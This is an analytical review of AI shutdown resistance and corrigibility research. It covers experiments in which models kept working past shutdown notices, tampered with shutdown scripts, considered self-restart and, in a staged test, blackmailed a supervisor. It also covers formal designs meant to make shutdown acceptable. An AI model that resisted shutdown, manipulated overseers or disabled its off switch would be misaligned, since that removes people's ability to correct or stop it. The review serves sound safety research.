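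Thorstad objects to the assumption that all the goals are equally likely. As in the example of the old lady, counting the bad options is a poor way to predict what someone will do. A person who has never seen an albino snake will probably not steal an unattended one, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features such as theft and danger and apply them in new situations, so a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. A model that has learned to honour requests to stop may likewise honour them in new situations.

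A defender can point out that Krakovna and Kramar list random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely these are to hold. CoinRun also shows that a trained agent can apply the wrong lesson in a new situation. The result also holds under a weaker assumption. If training makes each goal that accepts shutdown w times as likely as each of its swapped versions, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + w). With nine recurrent states, w would have to reach 9 for this lower bound to fall to one half.

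But w may well be far larger than 9. In the earlier example of four-digit addition, training favoured the right answers by a much greater margin. Until we can estimate w for shutdown, we can infer little about what a trained agent will do from the number of recurrent states. Thorstad grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more would improve safety. This concern is sensible, but the theorem isn't evidence for it.

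### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

The best-known experiment on shutdown resistance is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). As Thorstad reports, they asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

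Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. With an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% with an instruction to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt specified that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

In a follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Gemini did so in 7% of 1,000 runs, and in 84% when the prompt told it in advance to allow a shutdown. The team then told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others, and that the way to comply was to keep running the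 command. Compliance rose to 100%, and stayed there when the team told Gemini it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same prompts also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini.

Thorstad credits the explanation of *how* to comply, but the team changed two things at once, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The test also did not include Grok 4, the model that had resisted longest in the original experiment.

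Another of the team's tests is perhaps more informative about self-preservation. The team used the original instructions again but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three AI models complied every time. This fits Thornley's model quite well if they wanted to finish the task, since pressing the button after the work is done doesn't stop them from finishing it. The result doesn't support the idea that they wanted to stay on for its own sake.

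In the comments, one reader argued that ambiguous instructions were a poor explanation. The reader thought the models had worked out that staying on would help them finish, which is ordinary instrumental reasoning, and that a clear enough instruction merely outweighed it. This reasoning would get stronger as developers trained models on longer tasks, the reader said, and nobody could write an instruction against every harmful means to an end. One of the study's authors replied that models that resist only to finish an assigned task are much less worrying than models with lasting goals of their own, and that developers could tell the first kind that shutdown always comes first. Both accepted the results but disagreed about whether developers will be able to keep setting the goals of more capable models by instruction.

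Another problem with inferring motives from this experiment is that Gemini's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle. In the runs with an advance warning, it did so in 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply.

### Tests on newer models

In the trials by Biyani and colleagues described earlier, two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, almost always stopped when they could verify the request. Each failed to comply in at most 0.3% of responses on any of the three sets of tasks. When Fable 5 could not check who was asking, its failure rate on command-line tasks rose from zero to 23%. Suspicion of unsigned requests can also protect agents from false ones. When the researchers planted false requests in the files and query results that agents read during their work, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 runs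 and Fable 5 in one.

These trials test the first of Thornley's three conditions, shutting down on request, but not the second. Biyani and colleagues (Thornley among them) point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never sending a request. Models may do worse when they can tamper with the shutdown mechanism. In *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, Faisal (2026) reports that an outside assessment commissioned by DeepSeek found the model tampering in 40% of the relevant tests run without added guardrails.

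DeepMind's complete success with clearer instructions does not seem to be general. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of 15 models, states that clearer instructions reduce self-preservation "at most partly". It defines self-preservation broadly, as acting for any reason to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining.

A similar case has occurred outside a test. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an internal model read in a staff chat that its instance would be shut down for a system update. The model considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but dropped the idea, warned the researcher it worked for and left handover notes.

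Some of the most widely reported evidence comes from staged crises. In one that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment, which covered 16 models, and one other study, and rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak. In the scenario, the model could preserve its goal only by doing harm, so it may simply have been solving the problem it was given.

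Experiments like these can test some of what the theorems assume. They can show whether a model acts as if it prefers to carry on, and how a clear instruction or a reason to stop changes that, which is the effect Thorstad says Thornley leaves out. They are less good at showing why a model complies. A model that allows the shutdown may no longer prefer to carry on, or it may still prefer to carry on but be averse to touching the button. It violates Thornley's condition about manipulation only in the second case, and a single choice to comply doesn't show which case applies.

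Krakovna and Kramar's assumption is harder to test because it concerns the range of goals that training could have produced, while a test of one finished model examines only one result. Most of these experiments also supply the goal in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to be misaligned. Such tests would show how an agent with a bad goal responds when asked to stop, but not how often ordinary training produces such a goal.

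Thorstad's version of the problem is about situations where an agent would cause an existential catastrophe by carrying on. Researchers can only simulate such situations in experiments, and a simulation is much less informative if the model recognises it as one.

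## When uncertainty about its goal makes an agent defer

If a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm, as Thorstad argues, an agent that wants to avoid the harm has a reason to comply. Designers can try to build this reason into the objective by giving the agent the aim of satisfying a person's preferences, rather than a fixed reward function, and leaving it unsure what those preferences are. The agent in the first off-switch example knew exactly what it was maximising, so shutdown could only reduce its reward. An agent unsure of its goal can expect to do better by letting someone stop it.

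### Learning the objective from a person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a game between a human and a robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that adopted that function as its own might watch people drink coffee in the morning and conclude that it should want coffee too. In the cooperative version, the robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and updates it by watching what the human does.

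In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Because they share a reward, the human teaches and the robot learns without being told to.

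Games like this are hard to solve exactly, but researchers have made progress on large ones. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a method that produced an effective assistant in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues apply the same approach to shutdown. A robot is considering an action, and only the human knows what the action is worth. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

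Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The theorem holds for any belief the robot might have about the action. If the human is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when its value is not negative, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because deferring yields the action's value or 0, whichever is larger, while acting always yields the action's value and switching off always yields 0.

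The result depends on the link between the human's choice and the action's value. If the human decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act.

Whether the robot defers also depends on how uncertain it is about the action's value. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and at most 10 from deferring, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it thinks the human might wrongly refuse, it strictly prefers to act.

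Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the model is limited because the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, find out the value without losing anything, and then decide. That would also be worth 6, which is more than deferring to a human who sometimes errs. The robot would still start out uncertain, but its uncertainty would no longer give it a reason to keep the switch.

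### People who make mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. This beats acting only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability p ≥ 0.5, deferring beats acting only when e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure that its action is good will therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

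Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes a little more realistically, with people erring more often when less is at stake. The robot's incentive to defer still generally grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as people's choices become more random. Sometimes it should not defer at all. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

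Designers might respond by making the robot extremely unsure of everything, but this would again trade some performance for safety, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants makes worse choices. In the group's simulations, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns the human's preferences from them. It proves that obeying every order is the best policy if and only if the human is rational. With anyone else, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying, and its obedience falls as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best available action. A person would want this from a perfect assistant, but it means that the deference is temporary.

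Letting a robot judge which orders to follow is also risky if its model of people is wrong. Suppose the robot assumes that drivers care only about saving time and money, and a driver orders it to take a slower, more expensive route because it is quieter. No weighting of time against money would justify the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In simulations, robots whose models left out something people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations were more obedient, and still did better than a robot that obeyed every order.

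Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many considerations in the robot's model rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model can explain them. If too many orders look like mistakes, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which operating system version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

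| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person cannot tell which code it has, and does best to approve only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person can infer that any code it asks about is modern, and again approves only on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So under the best policy the assistant bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the two have the same goal.

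Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second example, there are three versions and two kinds of code, and all combinations are again equally likely.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
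|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time, for a payoff of 1. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The person can then block code B on version 1.0, the one disastrous combination, and allow it on every other version. This gives a payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for asking every time.

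It may seem odd to worry about a policy that maximises the person's payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about, in which case the loss of deference could matter a great deal. If the assistant can report everything it observes, it can always defer without loss. But a limited channel can make things worse. In one construction, adding a single possible message changes an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice. (Nayebi adapts their game in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) to prove a corrigibility guarantee that doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences.)

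### An answer the agent may not believe

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a little distrust is enough to make the theorem's conclusion fail. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. A perfectly reliable Alice would approve the booking 90% of the time, at an average value of 45, so asking her is worth slightly more, 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, and Rob does better to book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. The answer could be wrong because Rob mishears Alice, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

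Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a maximiser's choice. But deferring also means letting Alice decide. At an error rate of 2%, Rob could listen to Alice refuse and then book the hotel anyway.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. An agent that does not meet these assumptions may not want to listen. Neth notes that an agent especially concerned with worst cases may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that doubts its own updating may sometimes do the same, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

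Neth accepts the objection that Rob *should* overrule Alice if she is unreliable enough, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because the agent would defer to its designers even if they had not written down the right reward function. Once answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, and a good prior is presumably just as hard to write down as the right reward function. This is a serious problem because the agents that most need correction are the confidently wrong ones, which have the least incentive to accept it.

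An agent that usually defers may still be much safer than one with a fixed reward function. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, as in Stuart Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also sees no good reason to assume that failures would be rare.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The off-switch game predicts behaviour from an agent's beliefs. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt instead specify the behaviour directly and prove what follows from it, without assuming that the agent maximises anything or that the human is rational. They define three properties:

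- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents are certain to shut down. This includes requests that the human would not in fact have made.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue has lower expected utility than shutting it down. They may also request it at other times.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level.

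An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. The human's expected utility from such an agent is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In all other cases, the expected result is at least as good as shutdown. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

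Caution prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a power grid, so that letting it continue is worth −10 to the human and shutting it down is worth −20. A vigilant human has no need to ask it to stop, because stopping would be worse. The agent therefore never disobeys, but the human still ends up with −10.

Carey and Everitt also show why it matters that the agent follows instructions instead of relying on its own view of what people want. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wanted, and then does the opposite of what the manipulated user says. This works well for the user until their wishes change and they simply want the chatbot to obey. An obedient agent that ensures vigilance remains at least as good as shutdown after any change in the human's wishes that doesn't make the human less vigilant. An agent trained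 through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which it fails.

The guarantee still allows some manipulation, as long as the overall effect is good. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The main difficulty is that the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it. For now, the theorem is more useful as a standard for judging proposed designs than as a way to build one.

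### Would a capable agent stay uncertain?

An agent that learns from people will usually become more confident about what they want. In the worked example, evidence that raised the probability of a good action from 0.6 to 0.99 would lower the rate of human error the robot tolerates from 40% to 1%. This may do little harm if the robot's model of people is sound, since the robot will usually be right. But if the model leaves out something important, the robot can become confident in a mistake and stop deferring to the people who could correct it.

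*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls an agent's goal "settled" if the agent does not expect human intervention to teach it anything about its goal or catch its errors. Such an agent sees the human power of veto only as a threat to its goal, so it has an incentive to make a veto less likely. Clark accepts that a truly uncertain agent would prefer to defer under the conditions of the off-switch theorem, but conjectures that settled goals are the normal case in practice. Clark describes their prevalence as contested.

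The definition helps to separate an agent's confidence in its goal from its confidence in its actions. An agent can be certain of its goal and still value oversight because it expects to make mistakes. Suppose a coding agent knows that a correct program is worth 10 and a faulty one −10, and thinks its program is correct with probability 0.6. Deferring to a reviewer who never errs is worth 6, as before, even though the agent has no doubt about what people want. As Clark notes, this reason for deferring also weakens as the agent becomes more competent.

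An agent that is no longer uncertain about its goal might manipulate its overseers instead of openly disobeying them. Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare could leave it free to do so. If about 20,000 people oversee AI on behalf of 8.1 billion, and the agent adds up everyone's welfare, harm to the overseers barely affects the total. The argument fails if manipulating the overseers also harms everyone they represent, or if the goal forbids manipulation outright instead of weighing its harm against other benefits.

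The off-switch game suggests a partial test of Clark's conjecture. Researchers could vary how reliable an overseer is and how confident a model is in its plan, and see whether the model defers more when the overseer is more reliable or its own confidence is lower. If it does, it is probably treating human judgement as somewhat useful for correcting its own. If it defers equally in every case, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may have learned only to obey.

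## Objectives built to make shutdown acceptable

An agent that defers because it is unsure what people want may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Some designs change the objective or the learning rule so that even an agent certain of its goal gains nothing by avoiding shutdown.

### Compensating the agent for a press

In the earlier model of a shutdown button, the agent ignored the button only if its fixed reward for shutting down was between 7.75 and 10.25. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues developed further, replaces the fixed reward with one that follows the agent's own expectations. After a press, the agent gets the value it places on shutting down plus a correction term:

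correction = value expected without a press − value expected from shutting down

Suppose the agent values shutting down at 2. If it ignores the button, it expects 10 without a press, so the correction adds 8 and a press is also worth 10. If it discourages or provokes a press, it expects 9 without one, so the correction adds 7 and a press is also worth 9. In both cases the probability of a press doesn't affect the expected value, and the agent does best to ignore the button.

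*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the idea to any event that affects an agent's reward and that the agent can influence. In its example, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. The robot earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. A human checks one customer in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if the human finds that it made a mistake at the door. Two-thirds of the customers who look too young are too young. Giving such a customer a wristband is still worth about 0.99 to the robot, and refusing is worth 0, so it gives everyone a wristband.

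One remedy is to make the reward for a drink depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't change that by anything it does at the door, and it now serves only people it believes are old enough. This remedy doesn't suit a shutdown button, because people want the agent to respond to whether the button is actually pressed. For such cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke tie the reward to stand-in events that the agent cannot influence. All these methods have the advantage that people can apply them to a reward function too complicated for them to understand.

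The main weakness is that an agent indifferent to whether its button is pressed has no reason to keep the button working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an AI might find another use for the button's parts. If the parts are worth 0.1 to the agent in our example, dismantling the button is worth 10.1 and leaving it alone is worth 10. The paper suggests compensating the agent with the value it would expect from avoiding shutdown, which is 10.1 in this example. But an agent that keeps its button and carries on working gets only 10, so it would gain by provoking a press.

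The same weakness extends to any new agents it builds. If a helper without an off switch takes slightly fewer resources to build, the agent will build that one. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail their criterion about new agents, and left the problem open. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference can produce an agent that follows shutdown instructions and benefits its user. Their proof assumes that the actions best for the ordinary task also keep the human vigilant and leave the agent and its subagents able to shut down. This is a strong assumption, because the agent chooses those actions as if nobody will ever ask it to stop.

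### Learning algorithms that disregard interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Sorting earns 0.6 and fetching earns 1, so fetching is better if we ignore the walk. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for fetching to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

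Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's policy. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated overrides during learning, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

An agent that takes interruptions into account fails this test. In one example, the agent can earn 1 per step by moving between two states, or 0.9 per step by staying in the first. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second state, moving is worth at most 1.75, so it stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

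Whether a learning algorithm is safely interruptible depends on how it values the next step. Suppose an action leads to a state where carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and people force the agent to stop half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning values the action by the best next move, which gives 9 whether or not an interruption follows. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the move the agent actually makes, so the value averages 4.5 and the agent learns to avoid the state. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa so.

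The proof for Q-learning requires a finite environment, endless exploration and a way to get from every state to every other. The last requirement rules out permanent shutdown. The agent must also ignore some interruptions so that it can keep exploring. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions has the agent obey interruptions with probability 1 − c/log t at step t. With c = 1, it ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c would reduce this but also slow exploration.

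Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an ideal agent, one that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, can be made safely interruptible. This refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must learn to resist interruption. Safe interruptibility offers less protection than its name suggests, because it assumes a correct reward function and covers only the effect of interruptions on learning. Like the utility-indifferent agent, a safely interruptible robot has no incentive to keep its button working, or to go around the button's cable if driving over it saves time.

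### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's theorem about shutdown assumes complete preferences, and his own proposal drops that assumption. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests the proposal on trained agents. In the paper, a trajectory is an agent's whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preference is defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

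When the outcomes of an agent's actions are uncertain, this condition and some others imply a rule called Neutrality+. For each option, the agent works out the utility it expects given each possible run length, then adds these utilities without weighting them by how likely each length is.

Suppose a research agent can leave its shutdown button alone or interfere with it. Interfering takes time the agent could have used to find one fact.

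| Option | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected facts | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 5 | 10 | 1/2 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Interfere | 4 | 9 | 9/10 | 8.5 | 13 |

An agent that maximises expected facts interferes with the shutdown button, while an agent that follows Neutrality+ does not. If interfering had no downside, both totals would be 15 and the Neutrality+ agent would have no preference. The proposal therefore assumes that resistance always has some downside, which is usually but perhaps not always true.

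To train such agents, the researchers use a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent repeats the same task many times with no memory of its earlier runs. In run i, the function multiplies the agent's reward by λ^(a − (i − 1)/k), where λ is a constant below 1, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long trajectory in three of four runs. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, and a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Because the agent cannot remember which length is due, it does best to choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, proved that every policy that maximises this reward over more than one run gets the highest possible score on two measures:

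- **Neutrality** = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.
- **Usefulness** = Σ P(l) × (value expected at length l ÷ the most any policy could expect at length l).

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in grids of up to five by five cells, each containing a button that delayed shutdown. They trained the agents on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. For comparison, they also trained default agents whose reward was just the value of the coins they collected.

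| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that split its choices about 79–21 in every grid would get a neutrality score of 0.747, so these agents still favour some lengths quite strongly. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that they were more useful than the default agents, which did better on the training grids but worse on new ones. They suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

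A later forum post by the group, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training, both scored almost 1 on neutrality and usefulness in new tasks. The researchers then gave them an option that delayed shutdown but lowered their expected score for every run length. Before training, Qwen chose this option with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Neutrality+ would require a probability of zero, but the drop is substantial, and the training did not include this kind of choice. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so would have *raised* its expected score for every length, which Neutrality+ does not require.

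The training gives no guarantee about subagents. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers conceded that such an agent would build them if they seemed useful enough for every possible length. He expected copies of the agent to inherit its neutrality. He thought the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent does as well as it can for each length of run but ignores its own influence on the length, which is one of the best reasons for its choices. He compares it to someone who reasons that they will either be jailed for tax evasion or not, that in both cases they will wish they had kept the money, and that they should therefore not pay. This reasoning overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely.

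One of Cullen and colleagues' example grids shows how neutrality can reduce what an agent collects. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An agent that always presses the button collects 4. One that presses it half the time and takes the best available coin each time collects 3 on average, yet both score 1 on usefulness. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because we can put any number of coins beyond the button. As a share of the most an agent could collect, the loss stays below half when there are two possible episode lengths. With ten lengths and nearly all the coins at one of them, a fully neutral agent would lose about nine tenths.

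Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent would have to prefer the longer run to do well on that measure, and they think agents with such preferences are liable to resist shutdown. Thornley responds that in realistic, uncertain settings a neutral agent will act like someone who is certain they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment, and that such a person could still do most jobs well. The group has not yet tested this claim.

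Thorstad is right that the usefulness score leaves out a real loss, so the higher scores in the table don't show that neutrality comes without one. However, in these grids the agent gets the extra coins only by delaying its own shutdown, and the design is supposed to stop it from giving anything up to do that. Whether the safety tax is justified depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that they are likely to. The design also has an awkward feature: a perfectly neutral agent in these grids still presses a delay button half the time when it loses nothing by doing so.

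### Five objectives in order of weight

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi notes that utility indifference and safe interruptibility don't make an agent honest or ensure that its successors accept shutdown. His framework tries to satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria by scoring different kinds of good behaviour separately.

Nayebi begins with a no-go result for agents that maximise a single reward. The agent in his model can shut down, which earns 0 from then on. It can also rewire its reward, so that every later step earns more than twice the highest genuine reward. Some states are catastrophic for people but give the agent a positive reward. Suppose the highest genuine reward is 1, rewiring earns 3 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Genuine rewards are then worth at most 10 in total, and rewiring is worth 30. The agent therefore rewires its reward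 whenever it can. It refuses to shut down whenever carrying on has positive value, and it will pass through a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach a large enough reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all the criteria in every environment of this kind.

This conclusion depends heavily on the set-up. Shutdown is assumed to earn nothing, which rules out the compensation that utility indifference provides. Nayebi's solution also adds its scores into a single number. The no-go result doesn't apply to it because that number includes a direct reward for deference, and because his one-round game has no rewiring action.

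The game is Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, but the assistant can also send messages. The weights below are for an example in which the task score lies between −1 and 1, so its bound B is 1.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching off | 11 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 | 10 |
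| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if a chosen set of other goals is as attainable as before, down to −1 | 5 |
| Task | −B to B | 1 |

Nayebi's conditions on the weights, α₁ to α₅, ensure that the assistant can't make up for a safety failure by scoring better on objectives further down the table. One condition also depends on c_min. The proof works only if c_min is the mildest nonzero impact penalty, which is −0.5 in this example.

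| Change in behaviour | Condition | In this example | Least net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting instead of acting alone | α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅ | 11 > 9.5 | 22 − 19 = 3 |
| Telling the truth instead of lying | α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ | 6 > 3.5 | 12 − 7 = 5 |
| Avoiding the mildest impact penalty | α₄ > 2Bα₅/\|c_min\| | 5 > 4 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |

All three conditions hold. The following calculation explains the last column. An assistant that replaces a lie with the truth gains 2 × 6 = 12 on truthfulness and loses at most 5 on impact and 2 on the task, for a net gain of at least 5.

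Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for the human, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, has the least possible impact, and then does the task as well as it can. The assistant earns its largest reward for waiting, so it never does better by bypassing the human, as Garber and colleagues' assistant sometimes did. A corrigible assistant can still do harm. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, the assistant takes the action even though shutdown would be better. Nayebi rules this out by adopting Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

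### Learned scores and longer runs

A real assistant would have to learn these scores, and it would not find exactly the best policy. Let ε be its planning error plus four times the error in its learned objective. Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact is at most ε times the sum of the reciprocals of the three net gains. In this example, that sum is 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/0.5, or about 2.53.

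To keep the probability of failure below 1% with perfect planning, the error in the learned objective must be below about 0.001 in every possible situation, although the total score can range from −33 to 18. Nayebi's summary of the paper describes the learning error as mean-squared, which is a kind of average. The theorem requires the stronger bound on the error in every situation, because a model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in the rare situation where it matters.

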